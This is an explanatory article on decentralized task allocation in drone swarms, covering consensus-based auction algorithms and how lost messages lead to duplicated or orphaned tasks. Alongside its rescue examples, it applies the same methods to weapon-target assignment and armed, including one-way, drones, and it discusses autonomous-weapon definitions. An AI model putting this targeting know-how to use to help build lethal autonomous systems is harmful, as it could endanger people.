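# Decentralized task allocation and target assignment in drone swarms under intermittent communications

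## What does it mean for a swarm to divide tasks without a central controller?

Decentralized task allocation is the branch of robotics concerned with dividing work among a group of machines without a single computer assigning the tasks. Each machine uses its own data and the messages it receives to work out its part of the assignment, the list of which machine does which task. Researchers developed these methods for jobs such as survey, search and delivery, but the same mathematics can be used to assign targets to armed drones.

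A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions with one another, so a large group is not necessarily a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded every one of them. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) doubt that such a show counts as swarming. Some experts, however, consider as few as two drones a swarm.

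If four drones have to photograph ten sites after a flood, each needs its own list, and together the lists should cover every site once. The drones report by radio as they go. If drone A photographs the school while drone D is behind a ridge and misses the report, the school stays on D's list, and D uses battery power to visit a site A has already covered. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated a nearly identical case, with four robots and ten sites on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Each robot removes a site from its list after visiting it or receiving a report that places another robot there, so several robots may visit the same site when reports go missing. The simulation kept a true record of finished sites, but the robots' allocation software had no access to it.

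### The assignment problem

Number the drones $i = 1, \dots, N$ and the tasks $j = 1, \dots, M$. Let $c_{ij}$ be the score for drone $i$ doing task $j$, a number that the drone's software computes from value, distance, time and other factors. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if drone $i$ gets task $j$, and 0 if it does not. The best assignment solves

$$\max_{x} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

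subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ij} \le 1 \;\text{ for every task } j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij} \le L \;\text{ for every drone } i, \qquad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The goal is to make the total score as large as possible while giving each task to at most one drone and each drone at most $L$ tasks. With $L = 2$, the four drones in the flood can take eight of the ten sites, so two sites have to wait.

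If the scores are fixed numbers, a computer can solve this quickly even for large teams, but they seldom are. Suppose the school and the clinic stand side by side, a long way from drone A. Reaching either one alone takes a long flight, but once A has accepted the school, adding the clinic takes almost no extra flying, so the clinic's score goes up. *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets each score depend on the whole assignment and on arrival times. That makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Even four drones can divide ten sites among themselves in slightly more than a billion ways, counting the order of visits.

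Somebody also has to decide what the total should measure, because the drones cannot determine which goal suits the rescuers. Lott and Honary compare keeping the longest single route short with keeping the whole team's travel short. Limiting the longest route spreads the work, so the drones take the last photograph sooner, while limiting total travel can favour assigning neighbouring sites to a few drones and leaving others idle.

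### When two on one target is the plan

Operations researchers have worked since the 1950s on a military relative of this problem, the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it as

$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le W_i \;\text{ for every weapon type } i,$$

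where $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys it, $W_i$ is the number of such weapons available, and $x_{ij}$ is now a whole number that may exceed 1. The product is the probability that target $j$ survives everything sent at it. The sum is the value that the planner expects to survive overall.

The important difference is that a target is no longer limited to one weapon, because any weapon may fail and a second one raises the chance of success.

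The same formula applies to rescue. Suppose a missing hiker is in the forest with probability 0.7 and on the ridge with probability 0.3, and a drone that searches the right area finds the hiker half the time. The first drone sent to the forest adds 0.35 to the chance of a find, the second 0.175 and the third about 0.09. The first drone on the ridge adds 0.15. With three drones, the best plan therefore sends two to the forest and one to the ridge. Assigning two drones to the same task, which is waste in the flood survey, may be what the planner wanted here. To tell which it is, one needs to know how many drones the planner meant to send, as well as the list.

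In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues could find the best assignment for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods handle more than 10,000 of each in the static version of the problem, where all targets are known at the start. The paper itself deals with the dynamic version, in which new targets appear over time and the plan has to change with them. Problem size is thus a weaker reason to decentralize than it once was, but these solvers assume that all the data is in one place, and collecting it there requires a network.

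Pytlak and colleagues, who write about air defence, also place the calculation in a longer cycle, after threat assessment and target selection and before a check of the results. When the calculation starts, a person or a program has already listed the targets and assigned each one a value.

### The network as a graph

Engineers draw a drone network as a graph, with a point for each drone and a line between any two that can exchange messages directly. Drones joined by a line are neighbours. If A, B, C and D fly in a row and each can reach only the drones next to it, a message from A takes three hops to get to D. The diameter of a network is the number of hops on the shortest route between the two drones that are furthest apart, which is three in this example. It would be one if every drone could reach every other directly. If the link between B and C fails, the network splits into two groups,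 A with B and C with D, that can't exchange messages even by relay. This split is called a partition.

The diameter affects how long a team needs to reach agreement. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an auction which fixes one task at a time for the whole team needs roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the diameter in rounds of messages. Ten sites would take about thirty rounds when the drones fly in a row, and about ten when all are within reach of one another.

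In war, the links in the graph break and re-form. An opponent can jam a link with noise or spoof it with false signals, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list both, along with hacking, as weaknesses of radio communication within a swarm. Hills and buildings block signals, distance weakens them, and a drone that relays messages for others may crash or be shot down. Crews also switch off transmitters because a transmission can reveal a position. The pattern of message losses matters as well as their number. If one message in five is lost at random, a repeat will probably get through a moment later, but if the same share is lost in one long burst, a drone may fly for minutes on old data. Lott and Honary simulate both patterns, and a third in which the chance of delivery falls with distance.

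### A central planner, a copied planner, or bids

With a central planner, every drone sends its position, battery level and findings to one computer, which sends each drone back a list of tasks. Johnson and colleagues say this approach is usually preferred when tasks demand close collaboration, because one computer can weigh all the options together. The planner and every drone must be able to communicate in both directions for as long as the plan may change. A drone that loses contact is left with its last orders, and if the planner fails, no drone gets new ones. The survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the need to stay in touch with a fixed server also limits the missions a fleet can fly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy in which the robot with the lowest tail number takes over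 if the lead robot fails. If lost links split the swarm in two, though, each half could end up with its own leader.

A swarm can do without a central computer if every drone runs the same planning program on its own copy of the data and carries out its part of the resulting plan. Identical data give identical plans, so no drone has to wait for orders, but the drones must exchange messages until their data match. If the data differ, the swarm can miss a task without any drone detecting an error. Suppose B's battery is low, and the new figure has reached A but not C or D. On A and B, the program assigns the school to C, while on C and D it still assigns the school to B. Each plan is correct for the data it used, but no drone photographs the school. For methods that need team-wide agreement, Johnson and colleagues see two options when the network splits. The drones can wait for the link to return,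 which may never happen, or continue with those still in contact and hope that later changes in the network do not spoil the result.

Bidding requires less agreement. Each drone scores the tasks for itself and announces its scores as bids, and neighbours compare bids until they agree on the highest one for each task. The best-known method of this kind is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How described in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009). They proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the bidding produces an assignment without conflicts, and they showed that this holds even when the drones have different data about the situation. For example, A and C can disagree about B's battery, because they only have to agree on whose bid for the school was highest.

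Drones still have to receive each other's bids. If A and D both bid for the school from opposite sides of a partition, each stays the winner on its own side and both fly there. Claims are also provisional, because a higher bid may arrive late from a distant part of the network and change a task list that a drone has already begun. The resulting allocation can be worse than the one a central planner would have found. Johnson and colleagues accept these drawbacks because the method can keep working while the network is broken.

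Decentralization adds complexity that is justified only where links are bad. Johnson and colleagues see no reason to take it on if all drones can reach one another, bandwidth is plentiful and nothing is urgent, and Johnson's thesis, *Decentralized task allocation in communication contested environments* (2016), sets out to identify the settings that gain nothing from decentralization. Some designs combine central and local control. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), a central planner sorts the tasks into clusters and gives each robot a cluster, and the robot then chooses its own tasks within it.

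### What people order and what machines settle

All of these arrangements start with instructions from people. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish command, control and coordination. Command is what people order. Control is the architecture that distributes tasks within the swarm. Orders may go to one lead robot, to several squad leaders or to the whole group at once. Coordination is how the machines settle the rest, for example by following a leader, voting or holding an auction. In the flood, the command is "photograph these ten sites before dark". Control is the design choice to let the drones bid instead of having one of them assign the work. Coordination is the exchange of bids that sends D to the clinic. Control and coordination are hard to separate in an auction, because the same messages distribute the tasks and resolve the conflicts. "Control" here describes the design of the machines,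 whereas diplomats who speak of "human control" over weapons mean something that people do.

The 2020 study's statement that swarms were not yet operational is out of date, but its scheme has held up better. One of its examples comes from US Air Force tests of Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones worked out their paths in the air. The planners had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace. People still commanded the swarm, but they set the boundary of its airspace instead of each drone's route.

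The same shift is harder to accept when the task is an attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that people are troubled because the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. States have not agreed on a legal definition. The provisional wording in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and delegates argued at length over "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The addition matters because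 a weapon that leaves any one of the three steps to a person can fall outside the definition. In November 2026, the states gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

For a swarm, the definition gives clear answers only at the extremes. If a person names one radar station and the drones settle which of them flies there, a person has selected the target. If a person marks out an area and describes a type of vehicle, the drones fill in the list of targets themselves, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon system. The answer is less clear if a person approves ten targets but there are only enough drones for six, and the bidding picks the six based on scores, distances and whichever messages arrive. In the formulas, people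 can set the list of targets, the value of each and the number of drones to send, leaving the machines to decide only $x_{ij}$, or they can hand over any of those other choices too. The question is which choices stay with people, and which still do once the radio link fails.

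## How do drones agree on who does what by auction?

The auctions that drones run descend from a method for parallel computers. Bertsekas (1990), in *The Auction Algorithm for Assignment and Other Network Flow Problems*, explains the method, which dates from 1979. Bidders compete for objects, each bid raises an object's price, and the bidding stops when everybody has something. A small case shows how it works and what had to change before drones could use it. Three drones, A, B and C, have to survey three sites, one each, and their software gives these scores:

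| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The best of the six ways to pair drones with sites is A with site 2, B with site 1 and C with site 3, for a total of 18.

### Bidding with prices

In Bertsekas's auction every site has a price, which starts at zero. A drone without a site subtracts each price from its own score, takes the site where the most is left over, and raises the price of that site by

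$$\gamma_i = v_i - w_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $v_i$ is the best site's value minus its price, $w_i$ is the same difference for the second-best site, and $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed amount. If another drone held the site, that drone loses it and has to bid again.

In this example, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and A bids first. Site 1 is worth 9 to A and site 2 is worth 7, so A takes site 1 and raises its price to 2.25. After subtracting prices, site 1 is worth 5.75 to B and site 2 is worth 5, so B takes site 1 from A and raises its price to 3.25. Site 1 is now worth only 5.75 to A after subtracting its price, less than the 7 A can get at site 2, so A takes site 2 and raises its price to 1.5. C then does best at site 3, which nobody has bid for, and its bid, the fourth, completes the best assignment.

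Without $\varepsilon$ the auction may never end. If two sites are equally good for a drone, then $v_i - w_i$ is zero and its bid leaves the price unchanged. Bertsekas gives an example with three bidders, two equally attractive objects and a worthless third one, in which two of the bidders take the same object from each other forever. With $\varepsilon$ in the formula, every bid raises the price by at least $\varepsilon$, so the worthless object eventually becomes the better choice. The resulting assignment may not be optimal, but each of the $n$ bidders ends up within $\varepsilon$ of its best choice at the final prices, so the total score is within $n\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If all scores are whole numbers and $\varepsilon$ is below $1/n$, the assignment is optimal, because the error is less than 1 and two different totals differ by at least 1.

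The difficulty for drones is keeping track of the prices. Bertsekas notes in *Auction Algorithms* that the method still works when bidders use outdated prices, but the tests he cites ran on a machine whose processors shared one memory, which a swarm does not have. Robot teams have usually made one machine the auctioneer. Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, the MIT thesis behind much of what follows, points out that every drone then needs a direct or relayed link to that machine.

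### Bidding without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How dropped both the auctioneer and the prices. In their consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), a drone's bid is simply its score, and each drone keeps its own list of the highest bid it knows of for every task. Write $y_{ij}$ for drone $i$'s entry for task $j$. All entries start at zero, and every round has four steps:

1. A drone that holds no task compares its scores with its list. It can still win task $j$ if $c_{ij} > y_{ij}$.
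2. Among the tasks it can still win, it picks the one with its highest score and writes that score into its list.
3. It sends the list to its neighbours, receives theirs, and keeps the highest number for each task: $y_{ij} \leftarrow \max_k y_{kj}$, where $k$ runs over the drone itself and its neighbours.
4. If the highest number for its own task came from another drone, it releases the task and bids again in the next round.

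If the three drones are linked in a line, A–B–C, then A and C can communicate only through B. Information travels one hop per round.

| Round | New bids | A's list afterwards | B's list afterwards | C's list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site 1: A bids 9, B bids 8, C bids 5 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Site 2: B bids 5, C bids 4 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 |
| 3 | Site 3: C bids 3 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 3 | 9, 5, 3 |
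| 4 | None | 9, 5, 3 | 9, 5, 3 | 9, 5, 3 |

In round 1, all three drones bid for site 1. C gives it up because of B's bid of 8, although B loses the site to A in the same exchange. C's list does not show A's bid of 9 until a round later, but C was still right to give up the site, since any bid above 5 would have beaten it. From round 3 on, each drone holds a different site, though A's list does not show that site 3 is taken until one round later.

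The result is A on site 1, B on site 2 and C on site 3, with a total of 17. A planner with the whole table could get the same result by circling the highest number, crossing out its row and column, and repeating, which gives A's 9, then B's 5, then C's 3. This procedure is called greedy because it takes the best single item at each step and never goes back. CBAA must reach the same answer because no drone can outbid the highest number in the table, so that bid stands once made. Once word of that bid has spread, the same is true of the highest number among the remaining drones and sites, and so on down the table.

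The team lost the missing point at the first step. A beats B by one point at site 1 and by two points at site 2, so the team does better with A at site 2. However, A's bid of 9 doesn't reflect its good alternative. A bid in Bertsekas's auction does, because the increment depends on the bidder's second-best option. CBAA's simpler bid has the advantage that the limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the scores, whereas Bertsekas's auction tends to need more rounds as the scores grow relative to $\varepsilon$.

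All drones must break ties by the same rule, such as "the lower drone number wins". If each drone broke ties independently at random, two could both record themselves as the winner. In the version Lott and Honary programmed for their 2026 tests, robots bid according to distance and send only the entries that have changed. They also pass on other robots' bids, as B does here for A and C.

### Bundles of tasks

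CBAA gives each drone one task, but four drones covering ten sites need lists of tasks. Running CBAA repeatedly, with one task per drone each round, gives every drone about the same number of tasks, even when the site locations favor an uneven split. Drones could instead bid on packages of tasks, but ten sites make 1,023 possible packages, and choosing winners among overlapping packages is itself a hard problem.

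The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) avoids both. Each drone builds a single bundle, the ordered list of tasks it has claimed, and places a separate bid on every task in it. The bid is the task's marginal score, the amount by which the task raises the value of the drone's whole plan:

$$c_{ij} = \max_{n}\; S_i(p_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the drone's path (its tasks in the order it will fly to them), $S_i$ is the score of a path, and $p_i \oplus_n j$ is the path with task $j$ inserted at position $n$. The software tries every position and keeps the one with the highest score. The bundle holds the same tasks as the path, in the order the drone claimed them.

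Suppose each site loses five points of value for every minute before a drone arrives. Drone A can reach a school worth 100 points in six minutes, a farm worth 60 in two, and a clinic worth 70 in seven. The clinic is one minute from the school. From the farm, the school is six minutes away and the clinic is seven.

| Step | School | Farm | Clinic | A claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 35 | School |
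| 2 | – | 40 | 35 | Farm |
| 3 | – | – | 25 | Clinic |

At step 2, A does best to visit the farm first. The farm would earn 50 points, but the detour makes A two minutes late at the school, which loses 10 points, so A bids 40. With both stops in the plan, A reaches the clinic after nine minutes instead of seven and bids 25 for it. The bundle is now school, farm, clinic, while the path is farm, school, clinic.

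Now B bids 45 for the farm and wins it. Without the detour, A could reach the clinic after seven minutes, for 35 points, but its bid of 25 still stands. If C bids 30, C gets the clinic, although A would do the job better. In CBBA, a drone that loses a task therefore releases that task and everything it claimed afterwards, then rebuilds the rest of its bundle. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) explain in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that the later bids would otherwise be too low. A keeps the school, which it claimed before the farm. If it had lost the school, it would have had to release all three tasks.

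Engineers still build on CBBA. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), a satellite-tracking paper, uses it to divide work among satellites. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses a modified version to schedule observations. In that version, each satellite works out its best schedule with and without a new task and scores the task by the difference.

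### Withdrawn bids

Releasing tasks creates a problem that CBAA does not have. In CBAA, a drone gives up a task only when another drone outbids it, so the bids in the lists can only rise and it is safe to keep the highest. In CBBA, A has just released the clinic without being outbid, and the other drones' lists still show its bid of 25. A drone that could bid 20 would see the higher bid and not compete, leaving the clinic unassigned.

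The drones therefore exchange two more lists along with the bids. One names the current winner of each task, and the other records the time of the latest news from every other drone, whether it came directly or through a relay. For each task, the receiver of a message compares the sender's entry with its own and takes one of three actions, which Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, describe as follows. "Update" means copying the sender's entry. "Reset" means clearing the entry, so that the task is open again. "Leave" means keeping the entry as it is. The rules cover every combination of winners, and these are some of the cases in Brunet's version:

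| Winner in the sender's list | Winner in the receiver's list | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Receiver | Update if the sender's bid is higher |
| Sender | Nobody | Update |
| Nobody | Sender | Update, which removes the old bid |
| Receiver | Sender | Reset |
| A third drone | Receiver | Update if the sender has newer information on the third drone and the bid is higher |
| A third drone | Sender | Update if the sender has newer information on the third drone, otherwise reset |

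The third case removes A's old bid for the clinic. In the fourth case, each drone lists the other as the winner, so neither is going, and a reset lets both bid again. Whenever an update or a reset removes a task from the receiver's bundle, the receiver also releases the tasks after it.

CBBA also assumes that all drones exchange their lists in synchronized rounds. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues considered several ways to synchronize them. With a common clock, long rounds leave drones idle and short rounds exclude some of them. Waiting until every drone has answered fails as soon as one drops off the network. Their asynchronous version lets each drone bid and exchange messages on its own schedule, but it requires a rule table with more than thirty rows.

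### Why the bidding ends

The proof by Choi and colleagues rests on "reasonable assumptions" about the scores, and the main one is diminishing marginal gain. A task must never become more valuable to a drone because the drone has already claimed others. In symbols, if bundle $b$ is part of a larger bundle $b'$, and $f_i$ is the value drone $i$ gets from a bundle, then for any task $j$ outside both

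$$f_i(b \cup \{j\}) - f_i(b) \;\ge\; f_i(b' \cup \{j\}) - f_i(b').$$

Mathematicians call such a function submodular. A's bids for the clinic behaved this way, going from 35 to 35 to 25.

Some sensible scores break the rule. In the flood, the scores for the neighbouring school and clinic break it if the software subtracts flying distance. Suppose each is worth 50 as a first stop and 100 as a second. Drone A claims the school for 50 and then the clinic for 100. Drone D, coming from the other side, claims the clinic for 50 and then the school for 100. Each has outbid the other's first claim, so each must release its first task and the second task along with it. Both start again with the same scores and make the same bids. Brunet describes a loop of this kind with two drones and two tasks, and warns that such loops are hard to detect in a large fleet.

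The scores in the farm example avoid this trap because they depend on arrival time. A drone can't get to the clinic sooner by going to the school first, so the clinic's score can't rise above its starting value. For other scores, Brunet caps each bid at its previous level. A and D would then announce 50 for both sites, the tie-break would give both to the same drone, and the team would collect 150 points, the most it can get here. *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, by Johnson, Choi and colleagues, follows the same idea. Its drones rank tasks internally by the real scores but share bids that look as if they came from a submodular function. Tasks that depend on each other across drones need further rules. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, adds them for tasks whose value depends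 on whether, or when, another task gets done. A drone may bid for such a task in the hope that another drone will take the one it depends on, or wait until one has.

The pencil argument also works for bundles if marginal gains diminish, meaning that a drone's score for a task never rises as it adds other tasks to its bundle. The highest first bid in the fleet therefore can't be beaten later. Once that task is settled, the same is true of the highest remaining marginal score. CBBA thus reaches the same assignment as a central greedy procedure that assigns one task at a time and recalculates the scores after each step.

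The time limit follows from this. If $D$ is the diameter of the network, each settled bid reaches every drone within $D$ rounds. There are at most $N_{\min} = \min(M, NL)$ assignments to settle, for $M$ tasks and $N$ drones with room for $L$ tasks each, so on a fixed, connected network the auction ends within

$$T \le N_{\min}\, D$$

rounds. For the three drones on a line this gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ rounds, and they needed four. Four drones in a row with room for two sites each can settle eight assignments, so the limit is 24 rounds. Brunet considers the limit very unlikely in practice. Two drones at opposite ends of the network would have to contest one task after another while nobody else won anything, whereas normally the fleet settles many tasks at once. The bound says nothing about a network whose links come and go.

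No single drone can see that the auction is over, so the software has to infer it from the lack of new messages. The original rule was to stop after several rounds without new messages, while the 2026 constellation paper uses one such round or a fixed limit. In a test by Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, eight simulated drones with 35 tasks sent 956 messages before messaging stopped, most of them in the first tenth of a second. Many messages in the standard algorithm only repeat information already sent. Sao and colleagues let a drone transmit only when its list of bids or winners has changed, which would cut the three-drone example from twelve messages to eight over its four rounds. In simulations with 5 to 50 drones, this reduced transmissions by up to 52% and produced the same assignments.

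New tasks disrupt an allocation the drones have already agreed on. Suppose an eleventh site comes in when all four drones have two sites each. If they keep their bundles, none has room to bid on it. If they all start again, they may need the full 24 rounds to consider one more site. In *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, Buckman, How and Choi have the drones release only the tasks with the lowest bids. If the team releases four tasks, it needs at most about twelve rounds. The released tasks have to be the last ones in each bundle, because removing an earlier one would let later bids rise again.

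### At least half of the best total

If the scores are accurate, the greedy assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. With one task per drone, each pair the greedy procedure chooses rules out at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same drone and one with the same task. Both were still available, and the procedure always chooses the highest-scoring available pair, so neither can score more than the chosen pair. The chosen pair therefore scores at least half as much as the pairs it rules out combined. For bundles, the proof also requires diminishing marginal gain, because otherwise a task that scored low at first could become valuable later.

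A team can lose almost half of its best possible total score. If drone A scores 100 on the first site and 99 on the second, and drone B scores 99 and 1, A takes the first site and B gets the second, for a total of 101. Swapping the sites would give them 198.

Typical results are much better than that. In Brunet's simulations, with up to three tasks per drone, the bundle algorithm fell short of the best total by no more than about 4% on average, compared with roughly 10% for repeated single-task auctions. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues put CBBA's usual performance at 93% of the optimum. Brunet scattered the sites at random over a square, so different drones tended to value different sites most. Real sites may be clustered, with several drones competing for the same one, and the example with 101 points is then a better guide than these averages.

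### Agreement on bids, not on facts

When a CBBA auction ends, all drones agree on the winner of every task, though their maps may still differ. They don't have to match their data first, but no drone checks the winning bid. In the three-drone example, if A's map puts site 1 on the wrong side of a river, A might bid 9 for it when the correct score is 4. The auction still ends after four rounds with 9, 5, 3 on every list, and A flies to site 1. The team actually gets 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 points. With a correct map, B would have won site 1 and A would have taken site 2, for a total of 18. B's map may well have had the river in the right place, but B's software compares A's 9 with its own 8 and gives up the site, as it would if someone had made up the 9.

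Brunet tested this by giving each simulated drone its own errors about where the tasks were. At the largest setting, the average error was about 1.4 kilometres, the distance from the centre of a two-kilometre square to a corner. The assignments got worse as the errors grew, but the drones still agreed in three to three and a half rounds on average, and slightly sooner than with accurate maps. When their maps differed widely, fewer drones picked the same task first, so they had fewer conflicts to resolve.

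Quick and complete agreement is therefore no evidence that the drones have good information. If the tasks are targets, the final lists record which drone claimed each target, its bid, and how old that information is, but not what any drone's sensors recorded there or whether the object at that position is the one a person meant when the target was listed.

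## Why do lost messages leave some targets taken twice and others not at all?

In the three-drone auction, A, B and C ended up on different sites because B passed every bid along the line. Suppose the link between B and C fails after the first exchange. At that point A holds site 1, and B and C have given it up. As before, B then bids 5 for site 2 and C bids 4, but C never receives B's bid.

| Round | New bids | A's list afterwards | B's list afterwards | C's list afterwards |
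|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site 1: A bids 9, B bids 8, C bids 5 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Site 2: B bids 5, C bids 4 | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | 8, 4, 0 |
| 3 | None | 9, 5, 0 | 9, 5, 0 | 8, 4, 0 |

C keeps site 2 because its own bid of 4 is the highest it knows of. One broken link therefore sends both B and C to site 2 and leaves site 3 unvisited, so the team collects at most 14 points instead of 17.

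All three lists show site 3 as free, but each drone already has the one task it can hold. Three drones with room for one task each can cover three sites only if no two share a site, so each duplicate leaves a site orphaned. If no messages got through, all three drones would choose site 1 and leave the other two orphaned. If each also had room for three tasks, all three would set out to visit every site, creating duplicates but no orphans.

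An orphan can also appear without a duplicate. A may withdraw its bid for the clinic, as in the farm example, and fill its bundle with other sites. If the other drones never receive the withdrawal, those with lower bids still defer to A's old bid, and no drone visits the clinic.

### When the link returns

If B and C regain contact before either reaches site 2, they can quickly resolve the conflict. C receives B's list, sees that B's bid of 5 for site 2 beats its own bid of 4, releases the site and bids 3 for site 3. The lists settle at winning bids of 9, 5 and 3, as they would have without the break. The asynchronous version of CBBA by Johnson and colleagues also has B resend its bid with a new timestamp when it receives C's lower one, to confirm that its claim is still active.

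The repair has to arrive before the drone acts. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a variant of CBBA in which a robot keeps checking, while it works on a task, that it is still the rightful winner. With this check, C could turn round halfway to site 2 and lose only some flying time. If C has already photographed site 2, it can still go on to site 3, late and with less battery. If the task was an attack, the exchange corrects the lists but cannot undo the strike, and if C was a one-way weapon, it was destroyed in the strike and cannot take the missed target.

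### What drones can disagree about

If drones score the same site differently, as with the wrong map in the earlier example, the CBBA assignment gets worse, but two drones are not assigned to one site. The auction does not resolve other disagreements, because it only compares bids for the same entry on a shared list.

The drones' task lists may differ. A drone can't bid for a task it hasn't heard of, and it may even pass the task's location without doing the work. In a simulation by Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, 42 of 50 tasks appear during the mission, and a robot that crosses a task's location before learning of the task doesn't complete it. Every message in that simulation got through, but the experiment gives an idea of how much hearing of tasks late can delay their completion. When new tasks were rare,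 holding them back until four had accumulated delayed their completion by 20 to 24 seconds on average, and most of the delay was the wait before the robots heard of them.

Two sightings of one object can also enter the list as two tasks. If B and D both spot the same car but position errors put their sightings 40 metres apart, the list may show two cars. The auction then assigns one to each drone, and both fly to the same car even though every list agrees and every task has a single winner. Better radio links alone would not prevent this, since the mistake is in matching the sightings. Software that merges sightings too readily makes the opposite mistake. It treats two cars parked together as one task, which may leave the second car unvisited.

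A drone that misses a report of completed work may fly to a finished site, as D did when it missed A's report and went to the school. Drones can also wrongly conclude that a site is finished and leave it undone. In the benchmark by Lott and Honary, drones drop a site as soon as a report places a teammate there. Under that rule, if a drone's camera failed at the school, its position report could still make the others drop the site, leaving it unobserved.

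A drone may also crash while holding a claim. Drones apply the rules in the table by Johnson and colleagues only when a message arrives. If two drones both list a third as the winner, they keep that entry until one of them has newer information about the claim. A crashed drone sends none, so its bid continues to block all lower ones. Engineers can make claims expire after a period of silence, but the silent drone may be behind a ridge and still on its way. A short limit can therefore send a second drone to the same target, while a long one leaves a crashed drone's target unassigned for longer. No choice of limit avoids both problems, because the other drones can't tell a crashed drone from one that is out of contact.

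### Links that add up over time

The earlier limit on the number of rounds assumed a fixed, connected network, but the network doesn't have to be connected at every moment. Let $G_t$ be the graph of the links that deliver messages in round $t$. The drones can still reach agreement if there is a fixed number $\rho$ such that, for every $t$, the pooled graph

$$G_t \cup G_{t+1} \cup \dots \cup G_{t+\rho-1}$$

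connects all of them. For example, the link between A and B might work only in odd rounds and the link between B and C only in even ones. No single round connects all three drones, but any two consecutive rounds do, so $\rho = 2$.

To see why this is enough, follow one bid. As long as some drones haven't heard it, the pooled graph contains at least one link between a drone that knows the bid and one that doesn't. At least one more drone therefore learns of it in each window of $\rho$ rounds, and all $N$ drones know it after at most $N-1$ windows. The auction has at most $N_{\min}$ assignments to settle, one after another in the worst case, so it ends within

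$$T \le N_{\min}\,(N-1)\,\rho$$

rounds. For three drones with alternating links, the limit is $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ rounds, compared with six on the unbroken line.

The argument assumes that the tasks and scores stay fixed and that drones repeat old information when a link opens. The second assumption conflicts with limiting the number of messages. In the broken-link example, B's list stops changing after round 2. If B may transmit only after a change, it sends nothing when the link returns, unless its software also treats a restored link as a reason to transmit. Constant repetition would avoid this, but Sao and colleagues warn that CBBA's continuous messaging can congest the network and cause further losses.

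Eventual agreement may also come too late. If the pooled links connect the three drones every two minutes, a bid can take four minutes to reach all of them. A drone three minutes from its site will arrive before a bid that takes that long, so two drones can still take the same target even though the connectivity condition holds.

### When no window is long enough

If the swarm stays split, drones on both sides may claim the same task, as A and D did with the school. Even when some messages get through, acknowledgements can't rule this out. Suppose a fixed exchange of messages could guarantee that exactly one of B and C goes to site 2, even though any message may be lost. The exchange would have to work when its last message is lost, so it would also work without that message. The same is true of the message before it, and so on until none are left. The Paper Trail's *Consensus with lossy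 links* (2009), a blog post about how two computers open a connection, relates this problem to the FLP impossibility theorem. Consensus is in general unsolvable if messages can be delayed without limit, and a lost message can be treated as a delayed one.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it receives no messages. It can act on its last information and risk taking a target that another drone has already taken, or hold back and risk leaving a target untaken. Bapat, Bora and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication*, avoid relying on contact by having each drone compute the same fixed assignment for itself.

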